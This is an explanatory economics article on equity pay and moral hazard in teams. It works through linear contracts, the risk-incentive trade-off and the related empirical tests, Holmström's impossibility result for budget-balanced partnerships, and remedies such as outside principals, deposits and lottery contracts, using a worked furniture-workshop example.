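# Equity pay for teams under moral hazard: when a share of output beats a fixed wage

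## What is equity pay, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Equity pay gives workers a claim on the value of the firm that employs them. It can take the form of shares, options to buy shares, a portion of the year's profit or a partner's stake. Many employees besides executives receive it. Blasi and Kruse (2025), in *Employee Ownership and ESOPs*, estimate that about 18% of US employees owned part of their employer in 2022 and that 8% held stock options. Employers grant equity pay for several reasons, including to keep people from leaving, but the theory grew mostly out of the problem of moral hazard. If the owner of a small firm is absent and can't see how hard employees work, for example, employees paid a fixed wage may put in less effort.

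Suppose five people build furniture in a workshop whose owner lives in another town. Each month she sees the workshop's total revenue but not how hard each person worked. A good month may mean that all five worked hard or that a hotel ordered forty chairs, and a bad month may mean that someone idled or that the timber came late. She cannot pay for effort she does not observe, and she would struggle to prove in court that a particular worker had idled, so her contracts can refer only to the total. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when effort is costly to one party and the other can neither observe it nor write it into a contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) finds the same problem between a lawyer and a client and between a chief executive and a board.

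### A model of the workshop

The owner is the principal, the party that designs the contract and keeps the output left after paying the workers. There are N workers. Worker i chooses an effort eᵢ, zero or more, which costs him c·eᵢ²/2 in money terms. Because of the square, each further bit of effort is harder than the last: at effort eᵢ, a little more costs him c·eᵢ per unit. Output is

x = Σeⱼ + ε,

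where Σeⱼ adds up the efforts of all N workers and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The hotel order and the late timber are both in ε. A contract is a rule, announced before anyone starts, that sets each worker's pay as a function of x and of nothing else.

Holmström notes that with one worker and no noise in output, the owner could solve the problem by paying a set wage whenever output reached the right level and nothing otherwise. With noise, a worker who puts in full effort can still miss the target through bad luck, and when there are five workers, even an exact measure of total output does not show which of them fell short.

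When several people's pay depends on their total output, how hard each one works may depend on what he expects the others to do. The usual way to predict their efforts is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts, one for each worker, such that no worker could do better by changing only his own.

The benchmark is the first best, the efforts the parties would choose if the principal could observe effort and contract on it. One more unit of effort adds one unit of output and costs the worker c·eᵢ, so the first best is eᵢ = 1/c. If effort were observable, the principal could achieve this by paying the worker exactly the cost of the action she wants, and only if he takes it, as *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) describes. For the workshop, let c = 1 and measure money in units of $10,000 a month. A worker at the first best then adds $10,000 a month to the takings,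 at a personal cost he would value at $5,000.

Modelling output as the sum of workers' efforts leaves out complementarity, where one worker's effort is more productive when another works harder, as when a finisher's effort adds more because the joiner has worked hard. *Equity Pay in Networked Teams* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2023) includes it by adding a term that multiplies the efforts of each pair of collaborators. The simple sum is enough to show how a wage and a share of output affect effort.

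### Why a fixed wage yields no effort here

Suppose that the owner pays each worker a fixed wage w, which does not vary with output. Worker i's payoff is

w − c·eᵢ²/2,

and this is largest at eᵢ = 0, whatever the other workers do.

So in the only Nash equilibrium, everyone exerts zero effort. A higher wage doesn't change this, because w is the same at every level of effort. Holmström reaches the same result in a version with two levels of effort, where a flat payment is the best contract for a principal who is content with low effort.

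Now let her pay w + b·x. This is a linear contract: a fixed amount plus a constant fraction of output. The fraction b is its incentive strength, that is, how much a worker's pay rises when output rises by one unit. An equity share is the case with no fixed amount, a fixed fraction of the value the whole team produces, whatever that value turns out to be. (Usage varies. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, keep the word "linear" for this case alone.) The worker's payoff becomes

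w + b·Σeⱼ − r·b²σ²/2 − c·eᵢ²/2.

The third term is the risk premium, the extra expected pay that a risk-averse worker needs in order to accept uncertain pay, and r measures how much he dislikes risk. Holmström uses this form for workers with exponential utility (their distaste for a given gamble does not change as they grow richer) and normally distributed noise. Effort enters only the second and the last term. One more unit of it brings the worker b and costs him c·eᵢ, so he chooses

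eᵢ = b/c.

Any positive share b therefore yields some effort, and a fixed wage is the case b = 0. In the workshop, a worker who receives a tenth of output adds $1,000 a month, a tenth of the first best. The owner cannot set b = 1 for everybody, because five people cannot each receive all of the takings. Even with a single worker, the risk premium grows with the square of b, which limits the best share. In a team, each worker must also share the gain from his own effort with others and so works too little, which is called free riding.

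### What the bare model leaves out

Real workshops that pay fixed wages still produce furniture. Holmström observes that most employees receive fixed pay and that firms use pay for performance rather sparingly, so a model in which fixed wages lead to no output is missing something.

In the model, eᵢ = 0 can be read as the work a person would do anyway. Holmström treats effort as costly only beyond some base level, and a worker who takes pride in a good joint will do a fair amount before he minds. The model then concerns whatever the owner wants on top of that.

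The rest of the incentive comes from instruments other than pay. A foreman who walks the floor can observe some effort, and an owner who can dismiss people can motivate them even when the wage is flat. Repeated dealings also help. The owner can promise a raise next year based on an impression that no court would accept as evidence, and keep the promise because she needs people to believe the next one. Holmström adds promotion and reputation, which he thinks can motivate people strongly enough to make financial incentives unnecessary, and sometimes strongly enough to do harm. He also explains much office bureaucracy as a response to weak pay incentives. A worker at home has other uses for his time. If he kept the full value of his output, he would weigh them correctly by himself, but at a low b he gives the firm too little time, so the firm sets hours and forbids second jobs.

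Studies of industrial selling in the electronics industry, which Holmström discusses, found both commission and fixed wages in use. Independent sales representatives earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while sales employees earned fixed wages and could not. Firms tended to use employees where they found performance hard to evaluate and where work other than selling mattered. The zero-effort result is therefore best read as showing only that a fixed wage on its own gives a worker no financial reason to do more. Whether a firm needs to provide such a reason depends on how well its other instruments work.

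### The instruments

An ordinary share makes its holder a part-owner, with a vote, a right to dividends and, usually, the freedom to sell. Employers seldom grant shares without vesting, a condition the employee must meet before fully owning them, most often some years of service. According to Boardman Clark's *Specific Types of Equity Compensation*, an employee with restricted stock has the vote and the dividends from the day of the grant, but cannot transfer the shares and can lose them until they vest. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver shares once the vesting condition is met.

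A stock option is the right to buy shares at a price the firm fixes on the day of the grant. *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), gives the example of an employee with options on 1,000 shares at $10 each. A quarter of the options vest each year for four years, and he has ten years to use them. If the stock is at $25 after seven years, he buys the shares at $10 and gains $15,000. Some firms pay cash tied to the share price instead of issuing stock. Phantom stock pays the value of a number of shares, and stock appreciation rights pay the increase in that value.

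Profit sharing pays workers part of the profit, typically once a year, without giving them ownership. In a partnership, by contrast, the partners own the firm and divide everything it earns. Partnerships therefore satisfy budget balance, the condition that the workers receive exactly the whole output. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, includes that condition in his definition of a sharing rule. Ozdenoren and Rubanov (2022), in *Profit Sharing and Incentives*, suggest that law and consulting firms are so often partnerships because effort in them is hard to observe. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that a firm whose owner is partly separate from the workers has an advantage over a partnership, because the owner can use pay schemes that break budget balance.

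The largest vehicle for employee ownership in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)* (2025), the company creates a trust, which acquires company stock with the company's money or with a loan that the company repays. Employees receive shares in individual accounts, typically in line with pay and tenure, and the company buys the shares back at market value after they leave. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) counts 6,609 ESOPs in 2023, with 15.1 million participants. Worker cooperatives are far rarer, and Blasi and Kruse estimate that there are 900 to 1,000, with about 10,000 workers. The US Department of Labor has told Congress, though, that the number of cooperatives more than doubled in ten years.

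The value of b varies widely across these arrangements. Blasi and Kruse report that ESOPs in publicly traded companies typically own less than 2% of the stock. They count 8.5 million active participants in 403 such companies, or about 21,000 per company. If those participants split 2% evenly, each holds about a millionth of the company, and a worker who adds $1,000 to its value gains about a tenth of a cent. Privately held companies with ESOPs average about 410 participants in their data. Where the plan owns the whole firm, an equal share would be about a quarter of one per cent, and the same worker would gain about $2.40.

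### What a constant fraction captures and misses

The model's b·x captures the main feature these instruments share, which is that pay rises and falls with the whole firm's output and so depends on colleagues and luck as well as on the worker himself. A constant fraction is also hard to game. In Holmström's example, a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target pushes sales into the next month once she has made the target or sees that she cannot. Under a constant fraction, one more sale earns her the same on any day. Dütting and colleagues add that, under a broad range of assumptions, the contract with the best guarantee is linear, where a contract's guarantee is the worst result it can give across all the situations its designer considers possible.

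Options fit least well. On the last day of their term, the 1,000 options with a $10 exercise price are worth nothing whether the stock is at $5 or $10, while 1,000 shares would be worth $5,000 or $10,000. Above $10, each option gains a dollar for every dollar the stock price rises, just as a share does. Economists call this kind of payoff, which is flat at first and then rises, convex. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on the stock price, and when the price is far below $10, the options give little more incentive than a fixed wage.

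The model also leaves out resale, since it assumes the worker holds his share b until the output arrives. In practice he may sell as soon as his shares vest, and from then on his b is zero. Many private companies prevent this, intentionally or not, by forbidding sales until they go public or are acquired. The sale price also differs from the output x. It depends on interest rates, fashion and what buyers expect of future years, and much of its variance has nothing to do with anyone's effort. An employee may value his grant mainly as a bet on the price.

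The model's worker chooses only his effort, whereas a shareholder also votes. In a cooperative each member has one vote whatever his financial stake, so control can be entirely unrelated to the strength of incentives. The model also understates the risk of ESOPs. The Congressional Research Service points out that an employee whose firm gets into trouble can lose his job and part of his retirement savings together, but the term r·b²σ²/2 covers only the savings.

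### A share of the firm or a bonus on one's own output

*Incentive Design with Spillovers* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) gives two examples of pay for joint results: stock for startup executives and a bonus for a marketing team that reaches a sales target. Both depend on what the group achieves, but only the stock is a constant fraction of the company's value. A commission on a person's own sales differs from both because the owner has to know who sold what.

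Commission costs the owner of the workshop much less than equity when she can measure each worker's own output. A 10% commission on that output and a 10% share of the total, each with no salary, both pay a worker a tenth of whatever his extra effort produces. He therefore works equally hard under either, and each of the five workers adds $1,000 a month. The commission pays him $100, while the share pays him $500 because he also collects a tenth of what the other four produce. His effort costs him $50. If he is indifferent to risk and has no better offer elsewhere, $50 is the least he would accept, and the other $450 of his share is rent, meaning pay above that minimum that the owner cannot take back. Charging him $450 a month for his place in the workshop would recover it, but he would then owe her money in a bad month, which is ruled out by limited liability, the rule that a worker's pay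 can never be negative. Of the $5,000 that the five produce, she keeps $4,500 under the commission and $2,500 under the shares, so being able to see only the total costs her $2,000 a month.

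## How large a share should one worker get?

The tenth that each worker received in the workshop was arbitrary. The best share is easiest to work out when the owner employs a single joiner, because nobody else's effort affects his pay. Output is x = e + ε. The owner pays him w + b·x and chooses w and b.

### A worker who dislikes risk

As before, the noise is normal and the joiner has exponential utility, also called constant absolute risk aversion. His payoff is

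w + b·e − r·b²σ²/2 − c·e²/2,

and he chooses e = b/c. The owner does not mind risk and expects to keep (1 − b)·e − w. Holmström solves this model by first adding the two payoffs together. The fixed payment w drops out, since it only moves money from one party to the other, and the total surplus is

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²σ²/2 = b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²σ²/2.

The right-hand side is expected output, minus the cost of effort, minus the risk premium. Its slope in b is 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ², which is zero at

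b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

When the worker dislikes risk and output is noisy, the best value of the worker's share, b, lies strictly between zero and one. Raising b slightly above zero helps because effort grows in proportion to b, while the risk premium grows only with b². Lowering b slightly below one also helps, because a small drop in effort from the first-best level loses almost no surplus, while the worker's risk falls noticeably.

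As before, c = r = 1 and money is in units of $10,000 a month. A worker with r = 1 would give up $5,000 a month of expected pay to avoid a gamble with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the workshop's takings have a standard deviation of $10,000, and so a variance of 1, the best share is b = 0.5. The joiner then adds $5,000 a month to the takings. His effort costs him $1,250 and the risk premium is another $1,250, which leaves $2,500, half of what the first best would yield.

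If the variance is 4 (a standard deviation of $20,000), the best share falls to b = 0.2 and the surplus to $1,000. If the owner kept the share at 0.5, the risk premium would be $5,000, as much as the joiner's effort produces. After the cost of effort, the owner and joiner together would lose $1,250 a month.

Raising a worker's share b by one unit raises his effort by 1/c, where c is the cost parameter, so a worker with a high c barely responds. Holmström notes that such a worker should get a weaker incentive, because exposing him to risk does little to raise his effort.

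### What the fixed part of pay does

Since the fixed payment does not affect effort, its job is to divide the surplus and to make sure that the worker accepts. If u is what he could get elsewhere, after allowing for the effort and risk involved, the least the owner can pay him is

w = u + b²·(r·σ² − 1/c)/2.

Let u be zero. In the workshop with variance 4, w is $600 a month. The joiner's 20% share brings him another $400 on average, and the total of $1,000 exactly covers $200 of effort and $800 of risk. With variance 1, w is zero because the average income from his share covers both. With no noise at all, b = 1 and w is minus $5,000, so the joiner pays the owner $5,000 a month and keeps everything he makes. Holmström describes the same arrangement for a worker who is indifferent to risk and in effect rents the technology from the principal.

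As risk rises, pay should shift from the share to the fixed part. Shares alone may not work. With variance 4 and no salary, the joiner would refuse a share of any size, because its risk premium would always exceed his gain net of his effort.

A better outside offer changes only w. If another workshop offers him a job worth $3,000 a month, the owner should raise his fixed pay by $3,000 and leave b alone. This assumes that wealth does not affect his attitude to risk. If higher pay made him less averse to risk, the owner would also gain by giving him a larger share.

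### A worker who cannot pay for his place

According to the formula, a worker who is indifferent to risk should get b = 1, but only if he can pay the owner for that share. Few employees could pay $5,000 a month, and limited liability rules out such payments. Economists therefore use a different benchmark, which assumes both limited liability and a worker who is indifferent to risk.

Normal noise has to go as well, since it would sometimes make output negative, and with it the worker's share. Suppose instead that the joiner makes one large piece a month, which sells for 1 with probability e and otherwise brings in nothing. Expected output is still e, and he still chooses e = b/c. Suppose also that he has no better use for his time, so that u is zero. A positive fixed payment would then be a gift, since it would not change his effort, and the owner cannot charge a negative one. She sets w =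 0 and expects a profit of

(1 − b)·b/c.

The owner's profit is largest when the worker's share b is 1/2. Raising b a little makes the worker work harder, and the owner keeps 1 − b of each extra unit, but she also has to pay him more for the output he would have produced anyway. At b = 1/2 the gain and the loss are equal. The effort-cost parameter c cancels out, so the best share is a half whatever the value of c.

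With c = 1, effort is 1/2 and the owner's profit is 1/4, or $2,500 a month. The joiner receives $2,500 on average and his effort costs him $1,250, so he earns a rent of 1/8, or $1,250. The first-best surplus is 1/2, or $5,000. The owner could get him to produce it by setting b = 1, but she would then earn nothing.

The table compares this case with the two risky workshops, in dollars a month. In each column, expected output equals the sum of the four rows below it.

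| | Risk-averse worker, variance 1 | Risk-averse worker, variance 4 | Risk-neutral worker, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share b | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fixed pay | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Expected output | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of effort | 1,250 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Risk premium | 0 + 1,250 | 800 | 0 |
| Worker's rent | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Owner's profit | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

With these numbers, the owner chooses the same share and pays the same $1,250 whether it is a risk premium for the risk-averse worker (with variance 1) or a rent for the risk-neutral worker. The risk premium only compensates the worker for bearing risk, so he is no better off and neither party gains from it. The rent is a cost to the owner but a gain to the worker. Together, the owner and worker get $3,750 when the worker is risk-neutral with limited liability and $2,500 when he is risk-averse.

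Risk also affects the best share differently across the benchmarks. Under limited liability, the best share is one half whatever the variance. Recent models of equity pay often assume limited liability and workers who are indifferent to risk, so when strong incentives are expensive in those models, the expense comes from the rent paid to workers.

A worker with a good outside offer earns less rent, or none. Suppose the joiner could get a job worth $3,200 a month to him. A half share would not keep him, because it is worth only $1,250 to him after effort. The owner does best by raising his share, b, to 0.8, which gives him exactly $3,200 and leaves her $1,600. This is better for her than adding a salary because the larger share also makes him work harder. In the risk-averse model, the same outside offer would raise only his fixed pay.

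### Paying on more than output

So far pay has depended on output alone, but an owner often sees other things, such as customers' complaints or the sales of rival workshops. In 1979 Holmström and, independently, Shavell established the informativeness principle, under which an additional signal y is valuable for setting pay if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond that already in output x.

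Holmström explains the principle with a worker who chooses between low and high effort. Let f_L(x) and f_H(x) be the probability densities of output x under each, and let u′ be the worker's marginal utility of money. The contract s(x) that gets high effort most cheaply satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ·[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where λ and μ are positive constants that make the worker willing to accept the job and to work hard. If μ were zero, pay would be flat. Since it is positive, the worker earns more than the flat amount at outputs that are likelier under high effort, and less at outputs that are likelier under low effort. The owner pays as if she were a statistician inferring his effort, although she already knows that he will work hard under this contract. If a second signal changes the ratio of the two densities, pay should depend on it too.

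Even a poor signal of effort is therefore useful. Suppose output has variance 1 and customers' ratings also measure the joiner's effort, with independent noise of variance 4. The owner does best to give output four times the weight of the ratings. The combined measure has variance 0.8, which raises the best incentive strength from 0.5 to 0.56 and the surplus from $2,500 to about $2,780 a month.

A signal can also help even if it doesn't measure effort. If takings have variance 4 and three quarters of that comes from regional demand for furniture, which the owner can observe, she can subtract the effect of demand before she calculates the joiner's pay. The remaining variance is 1, so the best share rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the surplus from $1,000 to $2,500. Paying people relative to others who face the same conditions works the same way.

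By contrast, a signal that adds no information about effort should not affect pay. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest.

An equity share ties pay to one number and leaves all other signals unused. Vesting helps a little by letting later information affect the worker's pay, though Holmström suspects that executives' vesting periods may still be too short. He also gives reasons not to filter out everything. Removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, and comparing colleagues with one another can stop them cooperating.

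Workers can also often raise a measure without producing anything of value. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. By the figures Holmström cites, these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. Suppose the joiner can spend effort on furniture or on inflating the takings, each at a cost of e²/2, and the owner pays him b times the sum of the two efforts. He puts effort b into each, but only the furniture has value, so the surplus is b − b². The best b is a half, even with no noise and no risk aversion.

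### Do riskier jobs carry weaker incentives?

The formula b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²) implies that, other things equal, incentives should be weaker where output is noisier. Economists can test this without measuring r or c. Prendergast (2002) reviewed the tests in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* and found little support for the prediction. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who give their landlord part of the crop, found that farmers kept a larger share where returns were more variable. Of five studies of franchising, in which a company lets someone run an outlet and keep much of its profit, three found more franchising in riskier settings and two found no relationship. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), in *An experimental investigation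 of the 'tenuous trade-off' between risk and incentives*, count only four of the 26 studies Prendergast surveyed as finding the predicted negative relationship.

Aggarwal and Samwick (1998), in *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, studied the five best-paid executives at each of about 1,500 American public companies between 1993 and 1996. They estimated how much an executive's wealth, including stock and options, rose when the company's value rose by $1,000. For chief executives, the increase was $27.60 at the least volatile company, $14.52 at the median and $1.45 at the most volatile. These values of b are tiny, but they don't contradict the formula. It gives a small b when σ² is large, and σ² is very large for a company whose value can swing by many millions of dollars.

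But the same feature weakens the test. Larger companies have larger swings in dollars, and their chief executives usually own a smaller fraction, so company size alone could produce the pattern. When Aggarwal and Samwick measured performance in percentage returns, the relationship for chief executives still had the predicted sign but was no longer statistically significant. It was significant for the other executives. They also found little evidence that companies pay executives for performance relative to their industry, which the informativeness principle would recommend.

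Prendergast's own explanation is that risk affects which decisions a firm leaves to its workers. In his example, a construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its project manager there what to do and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit.

In Prendergast's model, a worker can do one of two tasks, whose payoffs are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and only he sees the payoffs. If the firm pays him for effort alone, he does whichever task he prefers, and the average payoff is zero. If it pays him for output, he picks the better task, which is worth σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. Paying for output is worthwhile roughly when 0.56σ exceeds the extra cost of measuring it. Prendergast assumes that the worker is indifferent to risk, so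 a higher σ only favours stronger incentives.

Some of the franchising evidence fits. In all eight studies that Prendergast cites on supervision, companies franchised more where outlets were harder to supervise directly, for example because they were far from headquarters. Lafontaine's 1992 study found more franchising where risk was higher but no significant link between risk and the royalty rate, as one would expect if risk has more effect on the decision to delegate than on the terms that follow.

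The argument depends on a good measure of output. If such measures are easier to manipulate in uncertain settings, the prediction can reverse. In Prendergast's example, a surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates can avoid risky patients more easily in experimental surgery than in routine appendectomies. He also discusses Ackerberg and Botticini's rival explanation that people who mind risk less may choose riskier work. Farmers with a low r would then grow the riskier crops and keep a larger share, and a researcher who could not observe r would find that risk and incentives rise together.

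Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter decides who faces risk and what the task is. Chowdhury and Karakostas had 360 students play employers and employees. Employers offered a fixed wage and a piece rate, and employees then chose an effort level from 5 to 10 at a known cost. Given the students' average risk aversion, the theory implied a piece rate of 20 without risk and about 13.4 with it. Employers lowered the piece rate and raised the fixed wage when there was risk. The amount of noise had no effect on the effort employees chose, as the rule e = b/c implies.

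Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, gave people real work to do and also found that principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when output was noisier. Unexpectedly, the workers produced substantially more with the noise, even though their incentives were weaker. One possible reason, which the model leaves out, is that people work harder to make up for losses that bad luck might cause.

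The changes in pay were small. *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the piece rate fell by 8.1% in the experiment with real work and by 12.7% in the one by Chowdhury and Karakostas, where the theory implied a fall of a third. It also reports that workers facing more risk did not ask for lower piece rates in experiments by Dohmen and colleagues (2021).

Corgnet and colleagues then ran a simpler test, offering 237 students a share of an uncertain output and asking how much fixed pay they would need on top to prefer it to a sure €10. In one of the 30 settings, the share was 0.7 and paid €2.80 or €7.00 with equal chances, so someone indifferent to risk would have asked for €5.10. In all 30 settings, students on average asked for more fixed pay when the random shock was larger. About half of individual choices followed this pattern, 31% did not change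 with the size of the shock and 20% went the other way.

Even students whose choices suggested they liked risk at the smaller shock usually asked for more when it grew. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people give too much weight to small chances of a good outcome, which makes small gambles attractive, but still dislike larger ones. The experiment supports the theory's claim that workers charge for risk. It doesn't test how much principals lower the share in response, because the experimenters set the share.

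## What is lost when many workers share one output?

A risk-neutral joiner who works alone can buy all of his output from the owner, and he then chooses the first-best level of effort. When several workers produce one output, they cannot each own all of it.

Suppose the five workers buy the owner out and become partners. Leave luck aside for the moment, so that output is exactly x = Σeⱼ. The partners agree on a sharing rule, which gives worker i the amount sᵢ(x) when output is x. The amount may be negative, in which case he pays a fine. Budget balance requires

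s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + s_N(x) = x

at every level of output. In 1982 Holmstrom proved that, for two or more workers who are indifferent to risk, no such rule makes the first best a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short if the rules are smooth. The first best, as before, is c·eᵢ = 1. Under the sharing rule, one more unit of effort brings worker i an extra sᵢ′(x), the slope of his pay, so he chooses c·eᵢ = sᵢ′(x). The two conditions agree only if

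sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every worker.

Each worker's pay must therefore rise by a dollar when output rises by a dollar, so the total pay of N workers must rise by N dollars. But if the payments always sum to output, total pay rises by only one dollar. Both conditions can hold only if N = 1.

That leaves rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose two partners with c = 1 should bring in $10,000 each, but the takings come in $1,000 short. Either partner could have caused this by working a tenth less, which would have saved him $950 of effort. Nobody knows which of them did it, so to deter both, the rule must cut each one's pay by at least $950, a total of $1,900. But the partners must share out all the takings, so their combined pay falls by only $1,000, and at least one of them gains by slacking. Holmstrom's full proof works the same way for any number of workers, because near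 the first best a small cut in effort saves a worker almost exactly as much as it reduces the team's output.

### Equal shares

If each of N partners takes x/N, each chooses eᵢ = 1/(N·c), which is 1/N of the first best. The partners' total surplus is 1/c − 1/(2N·c), compared with N/(2c) at the first best. With c = 1, in dollars a month:

| Partners | Each one adds | Total output | Surplus | First-best surplus |
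|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 9,950 | 500,000 |

Total output here is the same whatever the size of the partnership, because the work a new partner adds exactly offsets the effort lost when everyone's share shrinks. Five partners get 36% of the maximum possible surplus, and a hundred get 2%.

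Real partnerships lose less than the model predicts. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, cites Rosen's argument that partnerships would not have survived if the losses were large. He also cites Gilson and Mnookin's finding that large law firms are more profitable than small ones, though less stable. Partners care about their reputations and can watch one another, which the model leaves out.

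### An outsider who keeps the money

Holmstrom's remedy is to give up budget balance. The workers bring in a principal who does no production work. She pays each worker an agreed amount if output reaches its first-best level. If output falls short, she pays nothing and keeps what they have produced. Each worker's payment must exceed the cost of his effort, and the payments must total less than the first-best output.

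With two workers and c = 1, the target is $20,000 and first-best effort costs each worker $5,000. Suppose the owner promises each of them $9,000 if they meet the target. If the joiner expects the finisher to do his part, he gains $4,000 by doing his own and is paid nothing if he does any less, so he works. The finisher works for the same reason. The owner keeps $2,000. As equal partners, the workers would have gained $3,750 each.

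The contract works because a one-dollar shortfall costs the two workers $18,000 between them, whereas under budget balance it could cost them only a dollar.

It has other equilibria, though, as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. If the joiner expects the finisher to idle, he idles too, because making all $20,000 himself would carry a personal cost of $20,000. An uneven split of the work can also be an equilibrium. If the finisher will add only $7,000, the joiner still prefers adding $13,000, at a cost of $8,450, to losing his $9,000.

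Holmstrom also suggested a version without a target, in which each worker pays a deposit and then receives the full takings, so b = 1 for every worker. With deposits of $12,000, the owner collects $24,000 in deposits and $20,000 in takings and pays out $40,000, which leaves her $4,000. Each worker gains $3,000 after his deposit and effort.

### The owner's interest in failure

In the first of these contracts, the owner earns $2,000 when the workers reach the target and almost $20,000 when they just miss it. She could therefore offer the finisher $10,000 to leave one chair unfinished. If the takings are $19,900, she keeps $9,900 after paying him, he gets $10,000 instead of $9,000, and the joiner gets nothing for a month's work. A joiner who expects this will not work.

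Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that the outsider's own moral hazard can mean the proposed equilibrium is not credible. They offer this as a reason why firms supervise workers much more often than they use such contracts, even though the contracts would save the cost of supervision. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, note that an owner who has promised large bonuses may misreport or sabotage output, even without an accomplice. Deposits do not solve the problem, because with two workers the owner then pays out two dollars for every dollar that comes in.

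In reply, Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the principal can cheat and designed a way of paying her that removes her incentive to do so. An owner who expects to run the workshop for years also has a reason not to cheat, because few people would sign up after the first month in which she did.

The workers may also want to break the contract. Suppose an honest mistake reduces the takings to $19,900. Two partners with no outsider would have to throw the money away to carry out their threat, and they would rather tear up the contract and split the money. Since both know this in advance, the threat deters neither of them. Rasmusen explains that an outsider solves this problem because she would receive the $19,900 and so would refuse to renegotiate. Her wish to keep the money makes the threat credible, but it also tempts her to cause a shortfall.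 Legros doubts that partners would sign away their output, and notes that law partners generally share all their profit.

### When a missed target is bad luck

When output is noisy again, with a standard deviation of $5,000 a month, the two workers can do everything the owner asks and still miss a $20,000 target in half of all months. To keep them at first-best effort, the owner must promise each a bonus of about $12,500 for hitting the target. A risk-neutral worker would accept, since he expects about $6,270 a month for $5,000 of effort, but a risk-averse worker will want extra pay because he has only an even chance of getting the bonus each month.

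The owner can fine honest workers less often by paying a salary and imposing a fine only after a disastrous month. The fine must then be larger, because a little slacking hardly changes the chance of a disaster. If she sets the threshold at $10,000, two standard deviations below what hard work brings in on average, honest workers fall short in 2.3% of months and the fine has to be about $93,000 each. At $5,000, they fall short about once in 740 months, and the fine has to be about $1.1 million each. An honest worker pays an average of about $2,100 a month in fines at the first threshold and about $1,500 at the second, and the average keeps falling as the threshold drops.

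Holmstrom, using an idea from Mirrlees, showed that rare and very large penalties can bring a team arbitrarily close to the first best for suitable kinds of noise. Limited liability rules out such penalties, since no joiner has $1.1 million to pay.

Deposits work better when output depends partly on luck. Each worker's pay still rises by a dollar for every dollar of output, so noise does not weaken his incentive, and if he is indifferent to risk it does not make him worse off. But he has to put up at least $10,000 in advance, and the owner has to absorb the swings. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove a more general result in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*. If payments need to match output only on average, then for any efficient set of efforts that produces a surplus, some payment scheme makes those efforts an equilibrium. Someone outside the team must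 still cover any difference between payments and output in a particular month.

### Doing without an outsider

Rasmusen showed that partners who dislike risk may not need an outsider. His contract divides all the output among them, but by lottery if output falls short. Suppose the joiner and the finisher split the takings equally if they reach $20,000 and toss a coin for them otherwise. With r = 1, the joiner's best way to slack is to add about $2,300 instead of $10,000. The coin toss would then be worth only $4,100 to him after effort, compared with $5,000 if he works properly. The workers still receive all the takings, but the lottery makes the money worth less to them, which discourages slacking without an outsider. If r were 0.5, slacking would be worth $5,020 and the contract would just fail. The partners could rescue it by making the loser of the toss pay the winner another $1,000.

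Rasmusen compares two lotteries that larger teams could use. In a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen worker pays and the others share the proceeds. In a "massacre", everyone pays except one worker, who takes everything. The massacre is the riskiest lottery the partners can write, so if any balanced-budget contract deters slacking, the massacre does too.

Workers would want to abandon the lottery once they saw a shortfall, since they would all prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after the work but before anyone knows the output. An honest worker has no reason to object, because the result matters only if someone shirked. But Rasmusen's model assumes that luck doesn't affect output. If output sometimes fell short by accident, the massacre contract would punish almost everyone even when no one had shirked, and he concedes that its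 advantage over the scapegoat contract might disappear.

Partners who are indifferent to risk can also reach the first best if a shortfall reveals enough about who caused it. In an example from lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, three workers each either work or idle, and output depends on who idles. Suppose takings fall by $6,000 if the joiner idles, by $5,000 if the finisher does and by $4,000 if the upholsterer does. The partners can then tell from the total who idled, fine him and divide the fine between the other two. Identifying one partner who cannot have idled would be enough, because he could collect fines from everyone else, as an outsider would.

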